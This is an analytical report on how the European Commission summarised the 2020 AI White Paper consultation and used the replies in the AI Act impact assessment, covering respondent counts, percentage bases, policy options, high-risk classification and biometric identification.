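# The European Commission's summary report on the 2020 AI White Paper consultation and its use in the AI Act impact assessment

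## The consultation, the summary report and the impact assessment

The European Commission, the executive body of the European Union (EU), published its White Paper on Artificial Intelligence on 19 February 2020. A white paper sets out proposals for discussion before the Commission drafts a law, in this case on how the EU should promote and regulate artificial intelligence (AI). Until 14 June 2020, anyone inside or outside the EU could comment by filling in an online questionnaire, sending their own document, or both. The Commission published a six-page summary of the replies on 17 July. It used the replies again when it proposed the AI Act, a single law on AI for all sectors of the economy, on 21 April 2021. It published the proposal with an impact assessment, a staff document in which the Commission compares possible policies and explains which one it prefers and why.

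### The White Paper and its questionnaire

The White Paper has two halves, which the European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021) calls an "ecosystem of excellence" and an "ecosystem of trust". The first covers support for research, cooperation between member states and more investment, while the second covers rules robust enough to give citizens confidence in AI while still encouraging firms to develop it. According to the Commission's consultation page, *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a report on safety and liability came out alongside the White Paper. The questionnaire had one part each on excellence, trust, and safety and liability.

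In the first part, respondents rated possible actions to support AI, and most approved of nearly all of them. Action on skills was important or very important to 90%, support for research to 88% and coordination with the member states to 87%. The least popular actions were public-private partnerships, at 72%, and a special focus on small firms, at 69%, according to the extract in AENEAS's *Public consultation results on the White Paper on AI* (2020), a notice from an electronics industry association. These ratings give little information about priorities, since respondents did not have to choose between actions.

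In the second part, on regulation, the Commission asked whether existing law was enough, whether new duties should apply only to high-risk systems, and what to do about remote biometric identification (identifying people at a distance by their face, gait or voice).

The third part covered safety and who pays when an AI product does harm. Of the respondents, 60.7% wanted to revise the Product Liability Directive, the EU law that makes producers pay for damage from defective products even when they were not at fault, and 47% wanted to adapt national liability rules for all AI applications. Both figures come from Wahl (2020), *Commission: Interim Report on Consultation of AI White Paper*, a news item in the law journal eucrim.

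The second part of the questionnaire matters most for the AI Act because the European Commission confined the impact assessment to the legal framework for AI. It left liability rules and the revision of product safety laws to separate initiatives, and support for research and skills belonged to the other half of the White Paper. Although all the answers came from one questionnaire, a large majority in favour of more AI training or a new liability directive is therefore not evidence for or against the AI Act.

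Most questions were closed, with respondents choosing from fixed answers or rating an item on a scale from "not important at all" to "very important". Eighteen questions also had space for free text. *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo et al., 2021), written by outside consultants for the Commission, reports 6,667 free-text answers, or about 370 per question. On average, roughly three in ten respondents wrote an answer to each of these questions, so the written comments come from a smaller and presumably more committed group than the closed answers do.

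### Who replied, and out of how many

The Commission counts 1,215 contributions in its summary report. Citizens sent 406 of them, a third of the total, and businesses and business associations sent 352. Civil society organisations sent 160, academic and research institutions 152, and public authorities 73. The remaining 72 came from respondents who described themselves as "other". The respondents chose to take part rather than being selected as a sample.

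Other documents give "over 1,250", and the European Commission uses both numbers in the impact assessment, eight pages apart. The larger number includes position papers that arrived without a questionnaire. AENEAS quotes the summary report's reference to survey submissions "and standalone position papers". The totals differ by only about forty, but the consultants had 408 position papers to work through. Most of those papers must therefore have come from organisations that had also filled in the questionnaire, so adding the papers to the questionnaire responses would count many respondents twice.

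The percentages need more careful reading than the totals because the set of respondents used to calculate them changes from question to question. Respondents could skip a question or say they had no opinion, and the percentages also depend on whether the analyst counts people who did not answer. For example, the European Commission reports in the impact assessment that 89% of all respondents considered discriminatory outcomes an important or very important concern. The figures it gives by group are 78% for EU citizens, 76% for small and medium-sized firms, 90% for civil society and 91% for academic institutions.

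These figures cannot all have the same base. The Commission reports that EU citizens made up 35% of respondents, academic institutions 14% and small and medium-sized firms 7%. Civil society accounts for another 13%. Even if every respondent outside these four groups shared the concern, the overall figure would only reach about 88%. It must have been lower than that, because large companies are outside the four groups and only 89% of them shared the concern. The Commission probably dropped non-answers from the overall figure but kept them in the group figures. Among the smaller firms, for instance, 76% called the concern important and 5% called it unimportant, which leaves 19% who did neither.

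The possible error in the arithmetic is small and does not affect the finding that most respondents worried about discrimination. But it could by itself produce a difference of five or ten points between a group and "all respondents".

### The summary report and the promised synopsis

The Commission published the summary report 33 days after the consultation closed. Its staff had time to tabulate answers to closed questions but hardly enough to read several thousand comments and several hundred position papers, so the report focuses on quantities. The Commission calls the findings preliminary. It adds in a disclaimer that the report only summarises contributions, does not state the Commission's official position and is not based on a representative sample of the EU population. It refers readers to a later, full synopsis report for a qualitative analysis of the comments and papers.

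The status of the text is confusing, mostly because of the Commission. Its consultation page had announced a "factual report". In December 2020, Wahl treated the document as an interim summary and expected a detailed analysis to follow. Yet the Commission's results page, *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), labels the download "Final Report". The label may have been chosen carelessly, or the Commission may have later put a fuller version behind the same link; the page gives only the July date. Either way, the July 2020 text was a first count, and quoting it as the Commission's final account of the consultation misreads it.

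The results page offers the full set of contributions as a second download, but no document called a synopsis report. On that page, the European Commission wrote that an "in depth analysis" and a detailed impact assessment would come before any proposal. The analysis by stakeholder group appeared in April 2021 as Annex 2 of the impact assessment, which is where the Commission's own rules would normally place it. Annex 2 is therefore best understood as the promised synopsis, published nine months late under another title.

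### What the rules required

An impact assessment is meant to inform a political decision before the Commission takes it. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment of the Regulation on Artificial intelligence* (2021), the download page for the AI Act assessment, states that the document's purpose is to assess the case for action, the objectives and the effects of different policy options. The chapters follow that order, with staff first defining the problem and explaining why the EU rather than its member states should act. They then set objectives, describe the options, estimate the effects of each, compare the options and name a preferred one.

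The Commission's 2017 Better Regulation Guidelines, which applied at the time, called for a public consultation of at least twelve weeks for initiatives with an impact assessment. The White Paper consultation lasted more than sixteen weeks. Staff then had to analyse the replies by type of stakeholder and present the main views in the impact assessment, including opposition to the preferred option. They also had to annex a synopsis of all consultation activities, explaining how the results had influenced the proposal.

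Under the guidelines, consultation replies are one kind of evidence, alongside data, studies and expert advice, and are not treated as votes. An argument from one well-informed respondent can count for more than a hundred ticked boxes, so the written material deserves at least as much attention as the percentages.

### Where the replies appear in the impact assessment

The replies appear in three places, most visibly in boxes headed "Stakeholders views" in the main text. These boxes accompany the arguments that AI endangers safety, that it can discriminate, that existing law has gaps, and that new duties should be limited to high-risk systems. A typical box has an overall percentage, then figures for small firms, large firms, academic institutions, civil society and citizens. Several end with a breakdown of the minority. On safety, for example, the European Commission notes that 43% of those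 who did not think the issue important were EU citizens and 20% were small or medium-sized firms. Some boxes combine the consultation with other sources. The one on discrimination starts with a survey in nine member states by BEUC, the European consumer organisation, then turns to the consultation.

In the main text, the European Commission refers readers to Annex 2 for details of all the consultation activities and a breakdown of each group's views on the requirements for AI systems. The main text, the annexes and an executive summary are three separate downloads, so anyone who opens only the main text gets the boxes without the fuller analysis in Annex 2.

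CEPS, a Brussels think tank, and the consultancies ICF and Wavestone produced the supporting study. It has four parts: the risks of AI, the policies of other countries, the consultation, and the costs of complying with the proposed law. For the part on the consultation, Renda and colleagues analysed the free-text answers and screened the 408 position papers. They first present the papers' main arguments and then cover four topics: how to define AI, what regulation would cost, which institutions should oversee it, and what to require of high-risk systems. For each topic, they give key findings followed by a breakdown by type of stakeholder.

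This chapter provides the qualitative analysis that the summary report lacked, but it is only eleven pages long, with a one-page annex on method. Compliance costs take up more than fifty pages. Eleven pages is enough to describe which arguments came up and who tended to make them, but it leaves little room for the reasoning of any particular paper or for an unusual objection that only a few respondents raised.

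### The other evidence

The consultation was one of several inputs to the impact assessment. Work had begun in 2018 with the High-Level Expert Group on AI, 52 experts appointed by the Commission to advise it. The group revised its ethics guidelines in response to more than 500 submissions, and over 350 organisations tested a checklist based on the guidelines. After the White Paper, the Commission published an inception impact assessment, a short notice of the options it intended to study, and received more than 130 comments. It also held workshops and other events. The Commission lists all of these in the impact assessment, together with resolutions of the European Parliament and conclusions of the member states' governments.

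The Commission also had a survey of businesses by the polling company Ipsos, which covered 9,640 companies in 30 European countries. The survey covered obstacles to the use of AI, including legal uncertainty and lack of public trust, so the Commission did not have to rely on the 352 business replies to its own questionnaire for those subjects. It relied more on the replies for business views on the design of the law, such as the line between high-risk and other systems.

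### The baseline and the five options

The Commission compared every option with a baseline in which the EU passed no specific law on AI. In that scenario, the EU would still revise its laws on machinery and general product safety, adopt its planned rules for online platforms and encourage industry to regulate itself. Encouraging self-regulation had earlier been a separate option. Wahl describes four options in the preliminary assessment, starting with a "soft-law approach", meaning guidance without legal force. By April 2021, soft law was part of the baseline, and every option involved legislation.

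| Option | What the EU would adopt | Which AI systems would carry duties |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | No specific law on AI | None beyond existing law |
| 1 | A voluntary label | Those whose providers join the scheme |
| 2 | Separate sectoral laws, case by case | Risky uses named in each law |
| 3 | One horizontal law | Mainly high-risk systems |
| 3+ | Option 3 with voluntary codes of conduct | As in option 3; other providers may commit to a code |
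| 4 | One horizontal law | All AI systems, whatever their risk |

Options 1, 3 and 4 are more alike than the table suggests, because they differ mainly in who must comply and much less in what compliance involves. For option 1, the European Commission drew up five requirements: good data, documentation, information for users, human oversight, and accuracy with security. Joining the scheme would be voluntary, but a provider that joined would have to comply and could lose the label or pay a fine if it didn't. Option 3 makes the same five requirements compulsory for high-risk systems, and option 4 extends them to every system.

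Option 2 is the real alternative in legal design because each sectoral law could have its own definition of AI, duties and enforcement, with no common forum for the authorities involved. The EU would amend existing product safety laws one at a time, including those for toys, lifts, cars and medical devices. For uses that mainly threaten fundamental rights, such as recruitment software, it would need new laws or additions to old ones. The European Commission accepted that this would allow rules to fit each context, but objected that they could conflict where several laws applied to the same system and that completing all the legislation could take a very long time.

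Option 2 would also ban manipulative systems and general social scoring by public authorities, and limit remote biometric identification in public places. The Commission carried all of these measures over into option 3. The horizontal law would add a common method for deciding which systems are high-risk, and a conformity assessment to check each high-risk system against the requirements before sale or use. An outside body would carry out the check for some products, while the provider would do it alone for most other high-risk systems. National authorities would monitor the market afterwards. Outside the high-risk category, the only duties would be to tell people when they are dealing with a chatbot and to label deep fakes.

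The Commission preferred option 3+, which keeps the binding part of option 3 and adds voluntary codes of conduct, written by industry, for systems that are not high-risk. The codes would not need EU approval. Providers who signed up would assess their own compliance, and authorities could treat a breach as an unfair commercial practice.

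## Two questions that divided respondents: high-risk systems and biometric identification

The Commission's preferred option depends on distinguishing high-risk systems from all other AI. Respondents disagreed about that distinction and about biometric identification in public places, and no answer to either question received a majority.

### Limiting the duties to high-risk systems

The Commission asked people who thought new rules were necessary whether new compulsory requirements should apply only to high-risk applications, meaning those where "the possible harm caused by the AI system is particularly high". Of the respondents, 42.5% said yes, 30.6% said no, 20.5% chose "other", and 6.3% had no opinion.

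The "other" answers are hard to classify. EDRi, a network of digital rights organisations, published a guide for individuals who wanted to reply, *Public consultation on the "White Paper on Artificial Intelligence"* (2020). The guide recommended answering "no" or "other", and EDRi itself chose "other". It wanted a fundamental rights impact assessment for every AI application and an outright ban on some uses. SHERPA, an EU-funded research project on the ethics of AI, made a milder criticism in its *Supplemental Feedback to the European Commission on its White Paper* (2020). It suggested risk assessments for all AI, with lighter compulsory requirements for applications below the high-risk line. Critics like these wanted more than the Commission had proposed, though not necessarily the full set of duties for every system. Opposition to the limit was between 30.6% and 51.1%, depending on how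 many such critics chose "other".

Support for the limit was highest among business and industry respondents, 54.6% of whom agreed with it, according to the summary report. According to the impact assessment, 51% of small and medium-sized firms were in favour and 21% against, and large companies and academic institutions also favoured it. More civil society organisations opposed the limit than supported it. Citizens made up 45% of all opponents, civil society 18% and academic institutions 15%.

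The Commission gives no support rate for citizens, but the other figures allow a rough estimate of their opposition. If the percentages refer to all 1,215 contributions, there were about 372 opponents, including about 167 citizens. That is roughly two in five of the citizens who replied, twice the rate among small firms. By the same calculation, support outside business was about 38% and opposition was between 34% and 41%. The answers are decent evidence that business would accept a law aimed at high-risk systems, but weak evidence that anyone else preferred one.

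### Why the Commission chose Option 3+ over Option 4

Under Option 4 in the impact assessment, duties would apply to all AI, as some respondents wanted. The European Commission compared this option with the others on four objectives, cost-effectiveness, proportionality and fit with other EU policy. The ratings below are relative to the baseline.

| | Option 3 | Option 3+ | Option 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
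| Compliance and administrative costs by 2025 | €100–500 million | €100–500 million, plus voluntary spending | About €3 billion |
| Verification costs | About €100 million | Slightly above €100 million | €1–3 billion |
| Safety and fundamental rights | Better | Better | Much better |
| Legal certainty | Better | Better | Better |
| Enforcement | Better | Better | Much better |
| Single market | Better | Much better | Better |
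| Cost-effective | Yes | Yes | No |
| Proportionate | Yes | Yes | No |

The Commission accepted the opponents' main point that a law covering all AI (Option 4) would better protect safety and fundamental rights. It rejected that option because of the cost of the extra protection.

Renda and colleagues estimated the costs by working out how much staff time each requirement would take and pricing it at average wages in the information and communication sector. For one AI system, the supplier would spend up to €2,763 on data requirements, €4,390 on documentation and €3,627 on information for users, or just under €10,800 in total. The European Commission lowered this to between €6,000 and €7,000 because companies do some of this work anyway, and put the result at 4% to 5% of the €170,000 that an average system costs to develop. (These figures give 3.5% to 4.1%.) It then applied its percentage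 to €65 billion, the highest estimate of AI investment in the EU in 2025, to get a total of about €3 billion if the law covered all AI systems.

The figure for Option 3 is much lower because the Commission also assumed that only 5% to 15% of AI applications would be high-risk. Compliance costs the same per system under either option, so if 10% of systems are high-risk, Option 4 costs ten times as much. The Commission chose this range before the legislator had settled the list of high-risk uses, on the grounds that high risk is exceptional. A longer list would narrow the gap. If 30% of applications were high-risk, compliance under Option 3 would cost about €900 million, still less than a third of the cost under Option 4.

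The benefits of extending the duties to all AI are less certain than the costs. The Commission said there would be little or no additional benefit, but did not quantify this in the comparison. Elsewhere in the impact assessment, it accepts that the risks to fundamental rights are difficult to quantify. Its proportionality argument therefore rests partly on a judgement that it would be wrong to burden every supplier regardless of risk when most systems seemed harmless. It also argued that the burden could stop companies from developing low-risk AI that helps to protect rights, such as tools for detecting bias.

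The Commission chose Option 3+ over Option 3 because risk rises gradually from zero to extremely high, while a legal category has a fixed threshold. The voluntary codes of conduct in Option 3+ would give suppliers just below the threshold a reason to follow similar rules. The Commission preferred codes to a formal label, which half of the respondents had found useful, because it feared a label would be too complex and costly for small firms.

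EDRi had also objected that dividing AI into high and low risk was too crude, but it drew a different conclusion. It wanted more categories of risk, and it argued that voluntary controls for systems below the high-risk threshold would amount to letting big technology companies regulate themselves. The disagreement was about who should decide whether a borderline system needs safeguards, and the Commission left that decision to the supplier.

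The Commission cites the 42.5% figure beside its description of Option 3, and cites no consultation percentages in the later chapter that compares the options. The replies made the limit to high-risk systems easier to defend, but the Commission chose it on grounds of cost and proportionality.

### The two-part test for high risk

In the White Paper, the Commission proposed classifying an AI application as high-risk if it met two criteria. It had to be used in a sector where significant risks were likely, such as healthcare or transport, and its particular use within that sector also had to be risky. A few uses, including recruitment and remote biometric identification, would count as high-risk regardless of sector.

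The summary report puts support for this test at 59%, but only 449 respondents answered the question, so about 265 supported it, or 22% of all contributors. According to EDRi's guide, the online form showed the question only to those who had agreed that new duties should be limited to high-risk applications. The completed form from SHERPA, which wanted some duties for all AI, does not contain the question.

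The Commission therefore asked only contributors who already supported the limit whether they approved of the test. Even of this group, only about half said they did. If 42.5% of all contributors supported the limit, about 516 could have answered, and 265 approved of the test. The 59% therefore does not represent the view of respondents in general.

People outside this group could still object in writing. SHERPA doubted that the test would capture unforeseen or unintended effects. EDRi asked how the Commission would choose the sectors, whether they would include policing and migration control, and what would happen to social media platforms. It wanted a system's effect on people's rights to determine whether it was high-risk. The Scottish Government's response, *European Commission white paper on artificial intelligence*, describes the test as clear and easily understandable but warns that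 its simplicity might cause difficulties with complex uses. In July 2020, the European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body, recommended revising the definition of high-risk applications, according to the Brussels news agency Agence Europe.

By April 2021 the European Commission had dropped the sector criterion. It explained in a footnote to the impact assessment that broad sectors "are not really helpful to identify specific high risk use cases". An application can be harmless in a risky sector, as with document-management software in the justice system, or dangerous in a sector that nobody considers risky. The footnote does not mention the 59%.

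Only the latter argument counts against the White Paper's test. Document software in a court would have met the sector criterion but not the use criterion, so the test would correctly have left it out of the high-risk category. The flaw was that the test would miss a dangerous use outside the chosen sectors unless someone had written an exception for it. The European Parliament had nevertheless proposed keeping both criteria, with an exhaustive list of sectors that included employment, education, healthcare, energy and banking.

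The Commission replaced the test with two separate routes into the high-risk category. An AI system that serves as a safety component of a product would be high-risk if existing law already required an outside body to check that product. Any other system would be high-risk if its use was on a list in the law. To draw up the list, the Commission weighed how likely and how severe the harm would be, using ten criteria. They include:

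- how widely people use the system, and whether it has already caused harm
- how many people it could affect
- whether those people can opt out, and how vulnerable they are
- whether anyone can reverse the outcome
- whether existing law already offers protection or a remedy

Staff began with 132 use cases from a draft report by the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, then added uses that the Parliament had proposed and uses that respondents had identified as high-risk in the consultation. Respondents could name such uses in a free-text box on the questionnaire, where SHERPA, for example, listed AI in warfare, law enforcement and court decisions. These comments probably influenced the high-risk category more directly than the 59% did, since they supplied candidates for the list. The Commission excluded some candidates, treating purely military AI as outside the scope of the law and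 leaving out algorithmic trading because financial rules already covered it.

A fixed list of high-risk systems can miss new dangers, and the European Commission acknowledged that robust evidence of harm from AI was still scarce. It considered setting only general criteria in the law and making each provider assess its own system. This would have covered uses the Commission had overlooked, but providers would have had to spend money finding out whether the law applied to them. The Commission rejected the idea for that reason and proposed that it be able to amend the list later, after an impact assessment and a broad consultation.

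### Six answers on remote biometric identification

The question on biometrics covered face recognition and similar technologies in public places. EU data protection law already prohibited processing biometric data to identify a person, except under specific conditions. The Commission asked whether further EU guidelines or regulation were needed, and offered six possible answers.

| Answer | All respondents | Shares reported for particular groups |
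|---|---|---|
| Never allow it in publicly accessible spaces | 28% | Citizens 55.4%; civil society 29.5% |
| No use until specific EU guidelines or legislation exist | 29.2% | Academia 39%; civil society 36.2%; business 22.4% |
| Allow it only in certain cases or under certain conditions | 15% | Business 23.7% |
| Impose other special requirements | 4.5% | |
| No further guidelines or regulation | 6.2% | |
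| No opinion | 17.1% | Business 30.2% |

In the impact assessment, the European Commission states that 76.7% of respondents wanted these systems regulated "in one way or another". It reached this figure by adding up the first four answers (28 + 29.2 + 15 + 4.5). The total counts a ban as a form of regulation, so it combines respondents who would never allow the technology with those who would allow it under conditions. It shows that few respondents were content with existing law, but it is not evidence for any particular rule.

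Other sums are equally valid but support different conclusions. The ban and the answer "no use until EU rules exist" total 57.2%, the share who opposed any use at the time. The three answers that could be compatible with use under EU rules, which exclude the ban, total 48.7%. Both totals include the 29.2% who wanted rules first, and we cannot tell from their answer what rules they would have accepted. Some might have been satisfied with non-binding guidelines, since the answer covered either guidelines or legislation.

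Support for a ban came mainly from individuals. If 55.4% of the 406 citizens chose it, they account for about 225 of the roughly 340 votes for a ban. Support among all other respondents was about 14%, although it was twice as high in civil society. EDRi had strongly recommended this answer in its guide for people replying as individuals. Nobody knows how many followed the advice, and those who did may well have already held that view.

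### Why the Commission rejected a full ban

France, Finland, the Czech Republic and Denmark argued in their submissions that important reasons of public security might justify using biometric identification, under strict legal conditions and safeguards. According to the European Commission, France intended to create a legal framework for adding face recognition to video surveillance, while Germany had paused a plan to use it at 134 railway stations and 14 airports.

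The Commission wrote that biometric identification systems make it possible to follow the movements of anyone in the reference database and could discourage people from speaking freely or joining a protest. It still rejected a complete ban because that would prevent a few uses it considered justified. Its examples were responding to an imminent threat of terrorism and searching for offenders in certain serious crimes, where there was clear evidence that the crime was likely to happen at a specific place and time.

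The Commission therefore proposed to prohibit some uses of biometric identification and allow others under conditions. Only competent authorities could use the systems for security purposes, and they would need prior authorisation. The law would restrict who could be on a watchlist, what events could trigger a search, and where and for how long it could run. The Commission also rejected applying only the general requirements for trustworthy AI, because these would not stop arbitrary use.

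EDRi had argued that biometric identification in public places would lead to mass surveillance, and that the police would use it disproportionately against groups they already watched closely, such as migrants and racialised communities. The Commission's conditions only partly address this. To find one person on a watchlist, a camera has to scan everyone who walks past. Limits on place and time reduce the number of people it scans, but everyone within those limits is still under surveillance.

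The way the Commission presented the ban is also open to criticism. The Commission describes it as an option "requested by some civil society organisations", but the stakeholder box on the same page reports that 28% of all respondents and more than half of the citizens chose this option. Anyone who read only the argument would have thought that the demand came from a few campaign groups.

Civil society groups also campaigned outside the questionnaire. Twelve organisations started Reclaim Your Face, a campaign for a ban, and the Commission registered a European Citizens' Initiative (a formal petition) against biometric mass surveillance. In January 2021, more than 60 non-governmental organisations sent the Commission an open letter calling for "red lines", meaning uses of AI that the law should forbid.

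The Commission accepted part of the letter and proposed to prohibit general social scoring by public authorities, in which the state rates people's trustworthiness from their behaviour and then treats them worse in unrelated areas of life. Its own expert group had also recommended this. The Commission rejected the letter's demands for bans on predictive policing, on AI that allocates social security benefits, on AI in border and migration control, and on individual risk assessments in criminal law. It argued that the new requirements would make such systems sufficiently transparent, accurate and non-discriminatory, and would keep them under human oversight. It added that AI could help authorities distribute scarce resources and might reduce discrimination by human officials. This argument depends on the requirements working in practice, whereas EDRi had maintained during the consultation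 that some of these uses were incompatible with fundamental rights under any safeguards.

In late 2026, the AI Act still relies on a list of high-risk uses in eight areas, such as employment, education and law enforcement, but exempts some listed systems that pose no significant risk, as the EU's AI Office explains in the questionnaire answered in Homo Digitalis' *Targeted stakeholder consultation on classification of AI systems as high-risk* (2025). The Act also prohibits the police from using real-time remote biometric identification in public places, except to find victims of certain crimes, prevent imminent threats such as terrorist attacks, or locate suspects in serious crimes.

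## Scrutiny and criticism of how the replies were used

The Commission's Regulatory Scrutiny Board, an internal body that reviews draft impact assessments, examined the AI Act assessment twice before publication. It asked staff to make better use of the consultation, but its main objections were about other issues.

### The Regulatory Scrutiny Board's two opinions

Staff submitted a first draft of the impact assessment to the Regulatory Scrutiny Board on 18 November 2020. The Board met on 16 December and gave a negative opinion, so staff had to revise and resubmit the draft. The European Commission's *Regulatory Scrutiny Board Opinion* (2021) lists three reasons. The draft did not make clear how the law would interact with other AI initiatives, especially on liability. It did not set out the precise content of the options or explain why staff had discarded some. It also left unclear how much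 regulated systems would cost and whether those costs would shut small firms out of the market.

The sixth item in a separate list of seven improvements concerned the consultation. The Board wanted the draft to better reflect the views of different groups, "including SMEs and relevant minority views", and to discuss them in a more balanced way. It gave no examples, so it is unclear which views the draft had neglected.

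Staff responded by adding breakdowns by group of the replies on the problems with AI, the need for regulation, costs, the definition of AI, limiting the rules to high-risk systems, and biometric identification. Many of the group figures in the stakeholder boxes therefore probably date from this revision. Staff already had a preferred option by then, since the Board had commented on it in December. They could have used the overall results when choosing it, as these had been available since July. The group breakdowns seem to have been added more to answer the Board than to inform the choice.

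Staff resubmitted the draft on 23 February 2021, and the Board gave a positive opinion. Its one remaining criticism was that the draft did not justify its cost figures or give their sources. The Board did not mention the consultation again, so it presumably found the changes sufficient, but it did not comment on the accuracy of the new percentages.

A table attached to the second opinion lists the law's main benefit, fewer risks to safety and fundamental rights, as "not quantifiable". This may help explain why the chapter on problems features the consultation percentages so prominently. They quantify public concern, but the share of people who worry about a risk does not measure its size.

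The European Parliament's research service also reviewed the assessment after it was published. According to the service's digest *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022), Hubert Dalli wrote an initial appraisal of the assessment's strengths and weaknesses in July 2021. The digest also summarises a November 2021 briefing by Tambiama Madiega, who reported that stakeholders and experts generally supported the proposal but wanted a different definition of AI, more prohibitions and stronger enforcement. These views concern the proposed law and do not show whether the Commission had used the earlier replies fairly.

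### Self-selection and equal weight

People who answer an open consultation have usually heard about it and care about the subject. Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith (2023), in *AI Regulation in the European Union*, point out that nobody knows the full population of organisations with a stake in AI, so nobody can measure how far the respondents differ from it. Some earlier research on EU consultations found that the Commission had managed to reduce bias, while other research found that business was overrepresented, particularly on technical subjects that attract little public attention. AI is technical but attracts a lot of attention, so it is unclear which finding applies.

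Organisations can also coordinate replies. EDRi's guide recommended particular answers, and the Commission identified 16 "partly coordinated" comments calling for assessments of the impact on fundamental rights. These comments were similar, so they do not amount to 16 independent arguments. Coordination is much harder to detect in ticked boxes than in written comments.

In the overall percentages, a citizen counts as much as a trade association with thousands of members. A company can reply in its own name and also through several associations. The totals therefore depend heavily on who replied. On biometric identification, 55.4% of citizens wanted a complete ban, compared with about 14% of other respondents. If citizens had sent half of the replies instead of a third, and support within each group had stayed the same, overall support for a ban would have been about 35% instead of 28%.

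A survey with quotas avoids some of these problems. In June 2021, Scantamburlo, Cortés and colleagues surveyed 4,006 people in eight EU countries, with quotas for gender, age and region. More than half had a very positive attitude to AI, though most rated their own knowledge of it as low. *Artificial Intelligence across Europe* (2023), which reports the results, argues that consultations like the one on the White Paper reveal "partial information, if anything" about what people think. The survey's own sample has limits, because it came from a volunteer online panel and 40% of those surveyed had a degree. The survey also asked different questions, and a person can like AI in general and still consider discrimination a very important concern, so its results cannot correct the consultation percentages.

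The Commission never claimed that its respondents were representative, and the summary report has a disclaimer to that effect. In the impact assessment, the Commission treats the consultation as one source among several. It describes the law as "entrusted" to it by the European Council (the heads of state and government), "requested" by the Parliament and "supported" by the consultation results.

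This is a reasonable account of what such replies can contribute, but the presentation is less careful. For example, the stakeholder box on safety begins with a percentage of "all respondents" and has no reminder that they were self-selected.

### The safety figure

The same box illustrates the problem of changing bases. The European Commission states that 83% of all respondents considered danger to safety an important (28%) or very important (55%) concern. It then gives lower figures for most groups. The table shows how much each group adds to the total, calculated as its share of respondents multiplied by its level of agreement.

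| Group | Share of respondents | Found safety important or very important | Points added to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU citizens | 35% | 73% | 25.6 |
| Academic and research institutions | 14% | 80% | 11.2 |
| Civil society | 13% | 88% | 11.4 |
| Small and medium-sized firms | 7% | 72% | 5.0 |
| These four groups together | 69% | 77% | 53.2 |

For the total to reach 83%, 96% of the remaining 31% of respondents would have to agree, adding 29.8 points. But that group includes large companies, of whom only 83% agreed. If large companies made up more than about 7% of all respondents, the total could not reach 83% even if every public authority, business association and other respondent in that group agreed.

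As with the figures on discrimination, the most likely explanation is that only the group figures count blank answers. If about 7% of people in these four groups left the question blank, removing the blanks would raise their average from 77% to 83%. That is plausible, since about 5% of participants skipped the whole section on regulation. There is also some direct evidence in *A European strategy on AI* (Scalzo, 2021), a set of slides by a Commission official, which labels a page of consultation results "All respondents, excl. no answer".

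The 35% share given for EU citizens also cannot be right if it refers to the same total. The Commission counted 406 citizens among 1,215 contributions, or 33%, and that includes citizens of countries outside the EU. With 33%, the calculation would still require about 95% agreement among the remaining respondents.

Citizens seem ten percentage points less likely than respondents overall to worry about safety, and small firms eleven points less likely, but much of that gap could come from blank answers. This is an inference from the published numbers, and the Commission does not explain which respondents the percentages in the box are based on.

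### The 2023 re-analysis

Tallberg and colleagues analysed the individual replies to find out what businesses and other organisations wanted from AI regulation. They chose this consultation because it was the broadest held on the AI Act and received more submissions than later ones. It also dealt with general concerns, while later consultations focused on specific legislative proposals, and its numerical answers allowed them to compare many respondents.

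The study started with 1,216 replies, one more than the Commission counted. It excluded 460 that lacked information on who had sent them, because it compares types of organisation and countries. It also excluded 119 replies from outside the EU and 132 from private citizens, which left 505. The Commission had counted 406 citizens, so many of the 460 must have been citizens too. But the number of business replies also fell from 352 to 201, and academic replies from 152 to 85. Excluding 119 non-EU replies cannot account for both drops, so the study also lost many organisations in the EU.

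Tallberg and colleagues calculated two averages for each respondent, both on a scale from 1 to 5. The first covers six concerns: safety, fundamental rights, discrimination, unexplainable decisions, inaccuracy and difficulty in getting compensation. The second covers the importance of six mandatory requirements, on training data, record-keeping, information, accuracy, human oversight, and liability and safety. They treat a high score on the second as a preference for strict regulation. They then used regression models to estimate the average for each type of respondent.

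| Type of respondent | Concern about AI | Preference for strict rules |
|---|---|---|
| Business | 3.92 | 4.18 |
| Academic institutions | 4.39 | 4.54 |
| Non-governmental organisations | 4.60 | 4.72 |
| Others, including trade unions and public authorities | 4.57 | 4.76 |

Every group was concerned, which agrees with the Commission's figures on safety and discrimination, and every group considered mandatory requirements important. Business was less concerned than the others and wanted less demanding rules. Technology companies were about 0.4 points less concerned than other businesses, although the evidence for this difference is weak. They wanted rules of about the same strictness as other businesses did.

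The gap between business and other organisations was wider in countries with a stronger commercial AI sector. A business's predicted concern score is about 4.1 in the country with the weakest AI sector and about 3.8 in the country with the strongest. The results held when the researchers analysed each question separately, included respondents from outside the EU or left out organisations based in Belgium, where many lobby groups have offices.

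The difference between business and academia is hard to see in the Commission's safety box, where large companies (83%) appear slightly more worried than academic institutions (80%). One reason may be that the Commission combined "important" and "very important" into one figure, which hides how many respondents in each group chose the stronger answer. The business category in the re-analysis also includes small firms, which were less worried than large ones, and business associations.

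A high score for strict rules in the re-analysis means that a respondent considered the requirements important, but not necessarily that they wanted them applied to many systems. The scores therefore cannot show whether businesses would have preferred Option 3 to Option 4 in the AI Act impact assessment, or separate sectoral laws to either.

### Whether the choice came before the replies

The White Paper already contained much of the AI Act's design, so respondents were commenting on a design that the Commission had put forward. *Conformity Assessments and Post-market Monitoring* (2021), a guide to auditing under the proposed law, traces the Act's risk-based approach to the White Paper. The European Commission notes in the impact assessment that the White Paper and its accompanying safety report proposed combining a horizontal framework for AI with revisions of existing safety law.

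Respondents also replied before the Commission published its policy options. Agence Europe's *Commission publishes initial impact assessment on artificial intelligence* (2020) dates the inception impact assessment to 23 July, more than five weeks after the consultation closed. The assessment listed four options, ranging from no change to binding criteria for all AI. People could comment on these until 10 September, but the 1,215 earlier contributions to the White Paper consultation cannot be read as a choice between them.

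Staff sent the draft impact assessment to the Board ten weeks after that deadline. Six days later, on 24 November 2020, Scalzo commented on a draft slide about the future law. He suggested mentioning only general points "at this stage". The first was "Regulation of a horizontal nature; risk-based approach", and another was the combination of the horizontal framework with revised sectoral laws. A colleague, Ana Santos, agreed in a second comment and changed the slide. Both comments remained in the version dated 25 March 2021.

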